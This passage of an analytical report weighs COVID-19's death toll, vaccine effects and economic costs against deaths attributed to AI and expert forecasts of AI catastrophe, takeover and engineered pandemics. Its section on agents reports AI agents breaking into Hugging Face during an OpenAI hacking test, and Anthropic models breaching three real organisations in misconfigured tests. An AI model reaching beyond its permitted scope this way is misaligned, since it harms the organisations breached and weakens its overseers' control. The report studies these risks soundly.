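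The study's weaknesses don't all bias its results in the same direction. It can miss displacement, which doesn't always produce a shortfall in deaths. If a country had 30 fewer deaths because frail people had already died, but 40 more because COVID-19 was still circulating and hospitals had not recovered, it would have 10 excess deaths, and Chen and colleagues would calculate no ratio. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate displacement from other changes.

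The baseline may also exaggerate displacement in some countries and hide it in others. Death rates were rising before the pandemic in Greece, Latvia and Poland, so the model projected that they would keep rising until 2024. If the rise would have stopped anyway, the model predicted too many deaths, and that error accounts for some of the shortfall there. In countries where death rates had been falling, such as Australia and Norway, the model may predict too few deaths in 2024 and so hide a real shortfall.

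The results by age suggest that some displacement occurred. Among people aged 85 and over, ten of the 13 countries for which Chen and colleagues could calculate a ratio had significant displacement, ranging from 6% to 106%. Across all age groups, most of the significant results came from the countries the pandemic hit hardest, as one would expect if the virus had killed many frail people early.

If "soon" means within a year or two, the claim that the dead would soon have died anyway is therefore true of some very old people but false of most victims in these countries. We cannot yet tell from the data whether the claim holds for five or ten years, because a woman who died in 2021 but would otherwise have lived until 2027 does not affect the death counts of 2023 and 2024. The study also does not cover India or most of the rest of the world, where the victims may have differed in age and health.

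Applying Poland's ratio to the entire world would surely reduce the total too much, but it would still leave about 17.5 million of the 22.1 million excess deaths, two and a half times the number reported.

### Harm to the living

Life-years lost leave out illness that doesn't kill. Disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) include it by treating a year of poor health as the loss of part of a year:

DALYs = life-years lost + (number of people ill × disability weight × years of illness)

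The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If ten people each spend six months with an illness weighted 0.2, together they lose one DALY.

IHME's *Global Burden of Disease* study estimated that COVID-19 led to 212 million DALYs in 2021, more than any other single cause. Early deaths account for nearly all of these, though the total depends on what the researchers assume about long COVID, symptoms such as exhaustion and breathlessness that last for months or years after an infection.

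Ziyad Al-Aly and colleagues estimated in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that about 400 million people had had long COVID by the end of 2023. That number is uncertain because researchers define the condition in different ways and many of its symptoms are also common in people without it. The average duration matters at least as much as the number of cases. With a disability weight of 0.2, 400 million cases would amount to 40 million DALYs if they lasted six months on average, a small addition to the 500 million life-years lost to deaths. If they lasted a little over six years on average, long COVID would have done as much harm as the deaths.

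Mental illness also increased. WHO's *World health statistics 2025* (2025) says that anxiety and depression linked to COVID-19 reduced healthy life expectancy, the number of years a person can expect to live in good health, by six weeks worldwide. That was a fairly small part of the total loss of 1.5 years between 2019 and 2021. WHO says that by 2023 women's life expectancy had fully recovered, but that life expectancy and healthy life expectancy for the whole population were still slightly below their 2019 levels.

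Children rarely died of COVID-19, but they lost a great deal of schooling. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries, none of them low-income. They reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 that pupils had fallen behind by about 35% of a normal school year's learning. The World Bank and its partners estimated in 2022 that this generation could lose $21 trillion in lifetime earnings. That projection will be too high if the children catch up.

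In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund projected that the world economy would produce $13.8 trillion less from 2020 through 2024 than forecasters had expected before the pandemic. Adding this to the $21 trillion would not give a meaningful total cost of COVID-19, because the $13.8 trillion is output lost over five years, while the $21 trillion is wages that today's pupils will lose into the 2070s.

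The best-known attempt to put everything into one total is from October 2020, when the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in *JAMA* that the pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion. This was roughly 90% of the country's yearly output. They had four components:

| Loss | Cost (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 |
| Early deaths | $4.4 |
| Lasting damage to survivors' health | $2.6 |
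| Anxiety and depression | $1.6 |

They assumed that the country would largely contain the pandemic by the autumn of 2021, after 625,000 deaths, and valued each death at $7 million. The two larger components of their estimate were lost output and deaths. American output was back above its pre-pandemic level in 2021, so the estimate of lost output now looks too high. Deaths went far beyond 625,000. The American rate in the study by Chen and colleagues, 405 per 100,000, implies about 1.35 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2022, which alone would cost $13.5 trillion at the more usual value of $10 million each. The total of $16 trillion may therefore be about right or too low, but the breakdown is badly out of date.

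If each death is valued at $10 million, deaths account for most of the total harm. Someone who instead values COVID-19's victims by the years of life they lost will get a much lower figure, and should value the victims of an AI disaster the same way. Both figures should also include the same kinds of harm. If the COVID-19 figure includes lost schooling and depression, an AI figure that counts only deaths will make AI look safer than it is.

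### What the response prevented

All these figures describe the harm that remained after governments had closed schools and borders, people had stayed at home, and laboratories had developed vaccines in under a year. The economist Charles I. Jones, who uses this response as a precedent for spending on AI risk, treats about 4% of a year's output as money spent on saving lives.

The range of excess death rates among rich countries gives some idea of how many lives depended on the response. New Zealand closed its borders, kept the virus out for most of two years and vaccinated its people before letting it in. From 2020 to 2022 it had about 1,000 fewer deaths than expected. At Bulgaria's excess death rate, it would have had about 55,000 more than expected.

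Some of the difference is due to New Zealand's remoteness and its younger, healthier population rather than to policy. But Bulgaria also had restrictions and access to vaccines, so its death rate doesn't show what an uncontrolled epidemic would have done. In a preprint on life expectancy since the pandemic, Dowd, Schöley and colleagues likewise find lower overall mortality in countries that delayed widespread infection, such as Norway and Japan, although these countries' losses came later and lasted through 2024.

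Researchers have tried hardest to measure the effect of the vaccines, and the two best-known global estimates differ greatly. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that they prevented about 2.5 million over a period more than three times as long.

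| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | 2020 to 2024 |
| Method | Simulate the epidemic without vaccines | Multiply infections by the risk of death and the protection from vaccines |
| Deaths prevented | 19.8 million | 2.5 million |
| Of these, before the Omicron variant | Nearly all | About 1.1 million |

These totals differ by a factor of eight, but the estimates differ by a factor of 18 for roughly the months that Watson and colleagues studied. Particle.news reports that 57% of the deaths in the newer estimate were prevented during the Omicron wave, which began at the end of 2021. That leaves about 1.1 million for the earlier months.

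The main reason is that they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues built a model of how the virus spreads, fitted it to excess deaths in 185 countries, and ran it again without vaccines. In that run, countries reopen when they really did, and huge waves of infection follow. The model also includes people who were protected because vaccination kept someone else from infecting them. When Watson and colleagues fitted the model to reported deaths instead of excess deaths, the estimate fell to 14.4 million.

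Ioannidis and colleagues do not simulate these extra waves. They also assume that an infection was less likely to kill, so in their estimate vaccines saved fewer lives for each infection they made harmless.

The waves in the simulation by Watson and colleagues may be too large, because without vaccines governments would probably have kept restrictions for longer, and frightened people would have stayed at home whatever their governments did. A calculation that leaves out the extra waves has the opposite problem, since countries reopened in 2021 largely because they had vaccines. The true figure could easily lie between the two estimates, but nobody can observe a world without vaccines to check.

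Adding the deaths prevented to the 22.1 million excess deaths gives a total of between 25 and 42 million. This still understates the toll of an uncontrolled pandemic, because lockdowns and caution had already reduced infections in both calculations.

### Comparing like with like

A business-as-usual forecast assumes that nobody takes further measures against a risk. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London made such a forecast for COVID-19, projecting that the virus would kill 40 million people that year if no country did anything. There were roughly 3.5 million excess deaths in 2020. Errors in the model may explain some of the gap, but much of it is due to the response, since people changed their behavior as hospitals filled up.

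Many warnings about AI are forecasts of this kind. Suppose an analyst predicts that a virus designed with the help of AI would kill 60 million people if governments do nothing more to prepare. That is nearly three times the 22.1 million excess deaths from the COVID-19 pandemic, but the comparison is misleading because the COVID-19 figure includes the effect of the response and the forecast does not. If vaccines and restrictions would halve the number of deaths, the new pandemic would kill 30 million people, about 1.4 times as many as COVID-19 did. Comparing the 60 million with an estimate of how many people COVID-19 would have killed without a response also makes the gap much smaller.

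The size of the adjustment depends on how much time there is to respond, so it will not always be a reduction by half. COVID-19 spread over months and killed a small share of the people it infected, which gave governments time to react and laboratories time to produce a vaccine. An attack on power grids, or the release of several viruses at once, might leave much less time. If an AI disaster were so fast that no response could reduce its toll, the forecast without a response would also be the best forecast of the actual toll, and comparing it with the 22.1 million would be fair. Anyone making that comparison has to argue for this assumption, because it can change the result as much as the choice of death toll does.

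## Deaths and injuries attributed to AI so far

No health agency counts the people AI has killed. Road-safety regulators count crashes, courts hear claims about chatbots, public inquiries look into welfare systems, and journalists investigate military targeting. Their figures measure different things and don't add up to a death toll, but they put rough limits on the harm AI has already caused.

### Cars

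The best records are for cars. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars and of cars with driver assistance, which a person must supervise. According to IIHS (2026), an insurers' research institute, this is the only national reporting requirement for such vehicles.

Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counts 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated system was driving at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged, and the other vehicle ran into it in 97% of the rear-end crashes. A crash report therefore shows that an automated car was involved, but not that it was to blame. Espeland (2026), Wiacek's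 colleague at the regulator, cautions about the same data that "no safety claims are being made".

Investigators have found that AI helped cause some deaths, usually in combination with human error. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had apparently played a part.

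The strongest evidence that AI prevents injuries also comes from cars. Waymo's taxis, which operate in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

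| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

This is Waymo's analysis of its own product, although other researchers can download and check the data. Some of its choices count against Waymo, such as not adjusting the human figure for serious injuries to include crashes that nobody reported to the police. Other choices may favor Waymo. It lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, so the count of three could rise. Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest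 cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports and finds a mix of crash types consistent with these reductions, but its method cannot measure crash rates.

Fatal crashes are too rare for a good comparison between Waymo and human drivers. American drivers have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would have had three or four over the total distance Waymo has driven. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having no more than one over the same distance.

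### Chatbots

Most of what the public knows about deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits and the press. In November 2025, *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) listed 13 product-liability suits against AI companies. By October 2026, OpenAI alone faced dozens of private suits, according to *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints from two days that month.

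The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Eight of those 13 complaints came from state attorneys general, mostly over misleading safety claims, and one was about the collection of children's data. Many bereaved families never sue. News reports and court filings describe roughly 40 deaths, but their links to AI vary widely. Some people killed themselves after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in a shooting by someone whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned months before.

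In almost all of these cases, AI's causal role is alleged but not established. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports that the mother of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, claims ChatGPT encouraged him to end his life. OpenAI called his death tragic and said it was reviewing the complaint. A father makes a similar claim about Google's Gemini, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). Google and the chatbot company Character.AI settled with the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida and with families in three other states, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, but a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death.

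Chat logs can prove what a chatbot wrote to a person who later died, but not that the person would otherwise have lived. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At the world's average suicide rate, about 9 per 100,000 people a year, some 70,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it changed that number by 1% in either direction, it would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year. That is far more deaths than the lawsuits describe, and court filings would not record any that it prevented.

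A case involving medical advice has a clearer mechanism. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her anti-seizure drug. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for cutting the dose to zero in about 25 days, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. Her neurologist said he would not have considered reducing the dose. OpenAI says she used an older model that is no longer available. No court has ruled on the case.

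### Medicine, welfare and war

Researchers who study AI in hospitals usually count errors instead of deaths. In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported that a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed it. The study did not estimate how many people died because of these misses, and doctors could still spot the illness themselves.

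In Australia, an automated scheme called Robodebt accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money, often wrongly. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The scheme worked mostly by averaging people's yearly income over two-week periods, so many people would not call it AI.

Military targeting could account for more deaths than all the other categories together. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a machine-learning system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts check every target. Gaza's health ministry had counted more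 than 70,000 deaths in the war by the end of 2025, but no public record shows how the army chose each target. If the officers are right, AI may have played a part in thousands of these deaths.

### The agents that broke into computer systems

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. AI's causal role is unusually clear in both cases because the companies admitted it.

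Nobody has reported a death or an injury from these incidents. Bernard and Hendrix describe suits in which the state attorneys general cite the Hugging Face attack, but as an example of computer crime.

A cyberattack can kill people if it disrupts critical services. In 2024 criminals attacked a London hospital trust's laboratory supplier with ransomware, and the trust said in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

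### What the incident databases count

Two public databases try to cover all kinds of AI harm. Volunteers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, mostly from news reports, and editors group the reports by event. By October 2025 the database had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to search the news for cases. A hazard here is an event that could have caused harm but didn't.

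Neither total is a count of victims. The AI Incident Database includes events that "nearly caused harm" (Grey and Segerie, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025), and its entries range from car crashes to biased hiring.

A rise in reports also need not mean an equal rise in harm, because three things affect the number:

reports = harm per use × amount of use × share of harm that someone reports

Suppose people use chatbots four times as much as before, and journalists become twice as likely to write about a chatbot death. If each conversation is as dangerous as before, deaths will rise fourfold and reports of them eightfold.

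Crash counts for autonomous vehicles give some idea of how much the databases miss. Abraham and colleagues found 75 incidents involving these vehicles in the AI Incident Database over more than ten years, while the American regulator counted 1,493 crashes in four years. Journalists rarely report minor crashes. Reports also arrived an average of 170 days late, so a recent fall in incidents may only reflect the delay. Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for delays, media attention and the amount of use, but concluded that statistical models alone were inadequate. They recommend that experts judge whether a type of harm is rare, growing or under control.

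### Why nobody can estimate excess deaths from AI

For COVID-19, estimates of excess deaths got around the problem of missing reports. The method doesn't work for AI, for several reasons.

AI has no clear start date. Banks and hospitals used machine learning long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and AI use has spread gradually since, so there is no pre-AI baseline year from which to project expected deaths. There is also no unexposed population for comparison. Countries where people use little AI tend to be poorer and younger, and their death rates differ for many other reasons.

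Deaths linked to AI are also hard to tell apart from other deaths. Doctors can test for a virus, but Wan's death was recorded as epilepsy, and the others as suicides, car crashes or war deaths. A 1% error in expected deaths was enough to make the COVID-19 figure for 2023 doubtful, and an error of that size would be far larger than AI's documented toll.

If someone could make the estimate, it would measure AI's net effect, because lives saved would offset some of the deaths. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, for example, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 29% more cancers. That could prevent deaths, though the trial measured detection, not survival. Nobody knows whether AI has so far saved more people than it has killed.

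### Does a small toll mean a small risk?

People who think AI gets too much attention sometimes argue that it is a lesser concern than COVID-19 because it has killed few people, while COVID-19 has killed millions. They are right about the harm so far, even given the uncertainty described above. Documented deaths attributed to AI in cars and chatbots number in the dozens, compared with 7.0 million reported deaths from COVID-19. Even if AI had picked every target in Gaza, adding all 70,000 deaths there would bring the total to only about 1% of the pandemic's reported toll.

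The argument is much weaker as a guide to the future. Past deaths predict future ones only if the past is a fair sample, and the AI systems of 2026 can do things that those of 2022 could not. On New Year's Day 2020, nobody had reported a death from the new coronavirus, and its close relative SARS had killed fewer than 800 people in 2003. A ranking by deaths so far would have put the new virus below almost every known disease. The example is persuasive partly because of hindsight, since most new viruses never cause a pandemic, but nobody could have known from the death toll that day whether this one would.

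Even if AI were not changing, the record would be too short to rule out a substantial yearly risk of a major disaster. Suppose that every year since ChatGPT appeared had carried the same chance, *p*, of an AI disaster that kills a million people. The chance of four years without one is (1 − *p*)⁴. If *p* were 10%, that chance would be 66%. It would be below 5% only if *p* were above about 53%.

The absence of large disasters is still some evidence that AI is safer than the pessimists fear, and how much depends on what they expected to see by now. Suppose that in 2022 someone thought there was a 20% chance that AI was heading for catastrophe. If it was, they expected a 30% chance of an accident with at least 1,000 deaths by 2026; if it wasn't, 2%. No such accident has happened, so their 20% should fall to:

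(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 15%

Someone who had been 90% sure that smaller disasters would precede the catastrophe should lower their estimate of its probability to about 2.5%. People who expected no deaths until AI systems became far more capable have hardly any reason to change their minds, but the years without such disasters don't support their view either.

The same reasoning applies to incidents in which nobody died, such as the Hugging Face attack. If a pessimist in 2022 thought it likely that AI agents would break into real companies within four years, and an optimist thought it very unlikely, the attack is evidence for the pessimist's view.

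## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and how far to trust them

Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.08% to 21.5%. Some of that gap reflects real disagreement, but much of it comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". Some surveys define it as an event that kills a million people or costs $100 billion, and others as an event that kills a tenth of humanity. COVID-19 would meet the first definition but not the second, since it killed far more than a million people but far fewer than a tenth of humanity.

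### Mass death and extinction

Toby Ord published probably the most quoted estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He gave AI a one in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, engineered pandemics one in 30, and natural pandemics one in 10,000. In a 2024 essay, *The Precipice Revisited*, he described developments that had since raised the risks from AI and pandemics, and others that had lowered them.

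AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023, 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those it contacted. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A different group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI, and its median was 10%, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. If the wording can double the answer, many of these researchers probably had no settled figure in mind.

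The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict things, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events over months or a few years. They made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams. A catastrophe meant the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive, some 800 million. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause one by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, and reports that months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

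The Institute asked a new panel about disasters of the same size in May and June 2026. This time it described two possible futures. In one, AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it progresses rapidly and can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity:

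| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* describes a set of forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus in which AI accounts for nearly half of the risk, ahead of nuclear war and disease.

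The 2026 panel also considered a far smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought there was a 62% chance of this by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if it does happen, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16% for the experts. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

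### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest survey figures for the next few years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks within their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause by 2030.

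They did this both for business as usual and for a scenario called "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies take cost-effective measures against AI risks. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five that the experts rated most severe overall:

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
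|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The interval measures how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, not how wrong such experts could be.

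A risk counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of ten areas of harm. The threshold for physical harm was a million deaths, and COVID-19 caused about 22 times that, with 22.1 million excess deaths. The threshold for financial loss was $100 billion. Hurricane Harvey exceeded that in 2017, when it did about $125 billion of damage in the United States and killed roughly 100 people. Other areas had thresholds that can't be expressed in deaths or dollars, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy or a state with total surveillance. An AI failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic, as would a dictatorship that AI made permanent.

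The scale also describes a loss of $100 billion or more as "economic collapse", although $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. Experts would have imagined very different events depending on whether they went by the words or the number. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

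Nobody can tell from the published averages how much of the 21.5% is for mass death, but the experts often seem to have had other harms in mind. They gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of being catastrophic even with mitigations in place, and the comment that Saeri and colleagues quote in support is about energy use and pressure on resources. It's hard to see how data centres could kill a million people that way by 2030.

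The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 16% probability to an event by 2031 that kills as few as 50 people or costs $100 billion. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to catastrophe from a single risk by an earlier date, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher and their threshold for money was the same. They must have been either thinking largely of intangible harms or much more pessimistic than the other panel, and probably both.

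Part of the difference may arise because Saeri and colleagues report means and the Institute reports medians. If nine experts say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the mean is 14% but the median is 5%. The choice between mean and median matters most when experts disagree sharply, and Saeri and colleagues write that their experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

### Why the 18 risks don't add up to a near-certainty

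A reader who sees 18 risks with a chance above 10% each may conclude that some catastrophe is almost bound to happen. If the risks were independent, like separate throws of dice, the chance of escaping all 18 would be at most

0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15%

and the chance of at least one catastrophe would therefore be 85% or more. With the actual figures for the five risks in the table, it would be about 91%.

But the risks are not independent. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so one event would count twice. One risk can also lead to another, as when competition pushes developers to release unsafe systems. And if AI progress stalls, nearly all 18 become less likely.

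Suppose there is a one in four chance that AI goes badly wrong by 2030, and that if it does, half of the 18 risks reach the catastrophic level together. The average probability across the risks is then about 12%, much as in the survey, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 25% instead of 91%. The published averages are consistent with any overall chance from 21.5%, the figure for the most likely single risk, to near-certainty. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this overall chance, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

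Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalist forecasters would not know enough about 24 technical topics, but they note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes and that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry more than their colleagues. They describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies, and say that small changes to the scale could have moved a risk across the 10% line. They defend the results as agreeing with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is a loose standard, since an estimate of 10% would meet it even if the true risk were 2%.

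### Losing control

Paul Christiano co-invented the training method that made ChatGPT possible and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he wrote that AI could soon cause a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". His *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026) put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. These figures imply that he expects the yearly risk to rise, because after 4% in the first year it must average nearly 6% a year over the next two to reach 15% in total.

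Christiano added that the numbers express his subjective beliefs and do not come from a model that could produce precise or stable estimates. They also aren't probabilities of any particular number of deaths. He thinks most people could die if humanity permanently loses control of a superintelligent AI, but the numbers also include the chance of a loss of control in which nobody dies.

Two months later he gave three public lectures in Toronto, and reports of them include a third number. According to the transcript in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects them to be more careful, so a 50% risk on the fastest path can fit with 15% overall. For example, if he thought there was a one in five chance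 that developers would take that path, and a risk of about 6% if they didn't, the total would be about 15%.

In November he described the overall risk as "exceptionally high" without giving a new number. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so his claim implies that a typical listener has more than a 25% chance of dying because of AI at some point. This is compatible with 15% in three years only if the risk keeps growing and a takeover would kill most people.

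Christiano bases his argument partly on evidence that outsiders can't check. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his complaint that companies hold the key information. He said three researchers from METR had spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results.

Other well-known forecasts are about human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The summary at the top of that article uses the phrase "this decade" instead, which would shorten his forecast from ten years to about three. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's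 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the "doom" in p(doom), the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or humanity's loss of control over society. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun may therefore have different events in mind when they assess the risk. Yampolskiy has given a figure of 99.99%, while LeCun calls any figure a wild guess but thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

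### AI and human-caused pandemics

A pandemic that someone starts with AI's help is the scenario closest to COVID-19, and forecasters have studied it in more detail than most. Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the risk of diseases that kill more than 1% of the world's population. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the results:

| By | Engineered: superforecasters | Engineered: experts | Not engineered: superforecasters | Not engineered: experts |
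|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 8% | 1.69% | 5% |
| 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 3.62% | 8.14% |

Only 14 of the participants were biosecurity experts, so two or three different people could have changed the expert figures noticeably. COVID-19 would not have counted, since it killed about 0.3% of the world's population. At this size, both groups thought that engineered and other diseases were about equally dangerous over the century, whereas Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 300. Engineering a disease seems to matter most for the very worst outcomes. For natural diseases that kill over 10% of humanity, the experts were even slightly less worried than the superforecasters, at 0.85% against 1%, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

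In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if large language models, the systems behind chatbots, gained certain abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

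The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if the models had these abilities. With two safeguards, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger protections on the AI models themselves, the estimate fell to about 0.4%, so the experts evidently thought most of the added risk was avoidable. Over ten years at the same yearly risk, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% at the baseline, 14% with the more capable models, and 4% with those models and the safeguards.

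The baseline is hard to estimate. The influenza pandemic of 1977 killed perhaps 700,000 people, and many scientists suspect that it began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. If it did, and if accidents count, there has been at least one human-caused epidemic of this size in about 50 years, which suggests a risk closer to 2% a year than to 0.3%. But this estimate is little better than a guess, because it is based on one disputed case.

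In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described studies of AI-related biological risk as early-stage and often speculative. There is now better evidence on whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience. Active Site, a research organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks related to building a virus. Some had language models from mid-2025, and others had only the internet. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

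The Forecasting Research Institute had asked superforecasters and experts in biosecurity and virology to predict this result. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 and came closer to agreement. They said that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would about double. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the trial, so the result is more useful for judging the forecasters than for judging the danger today.

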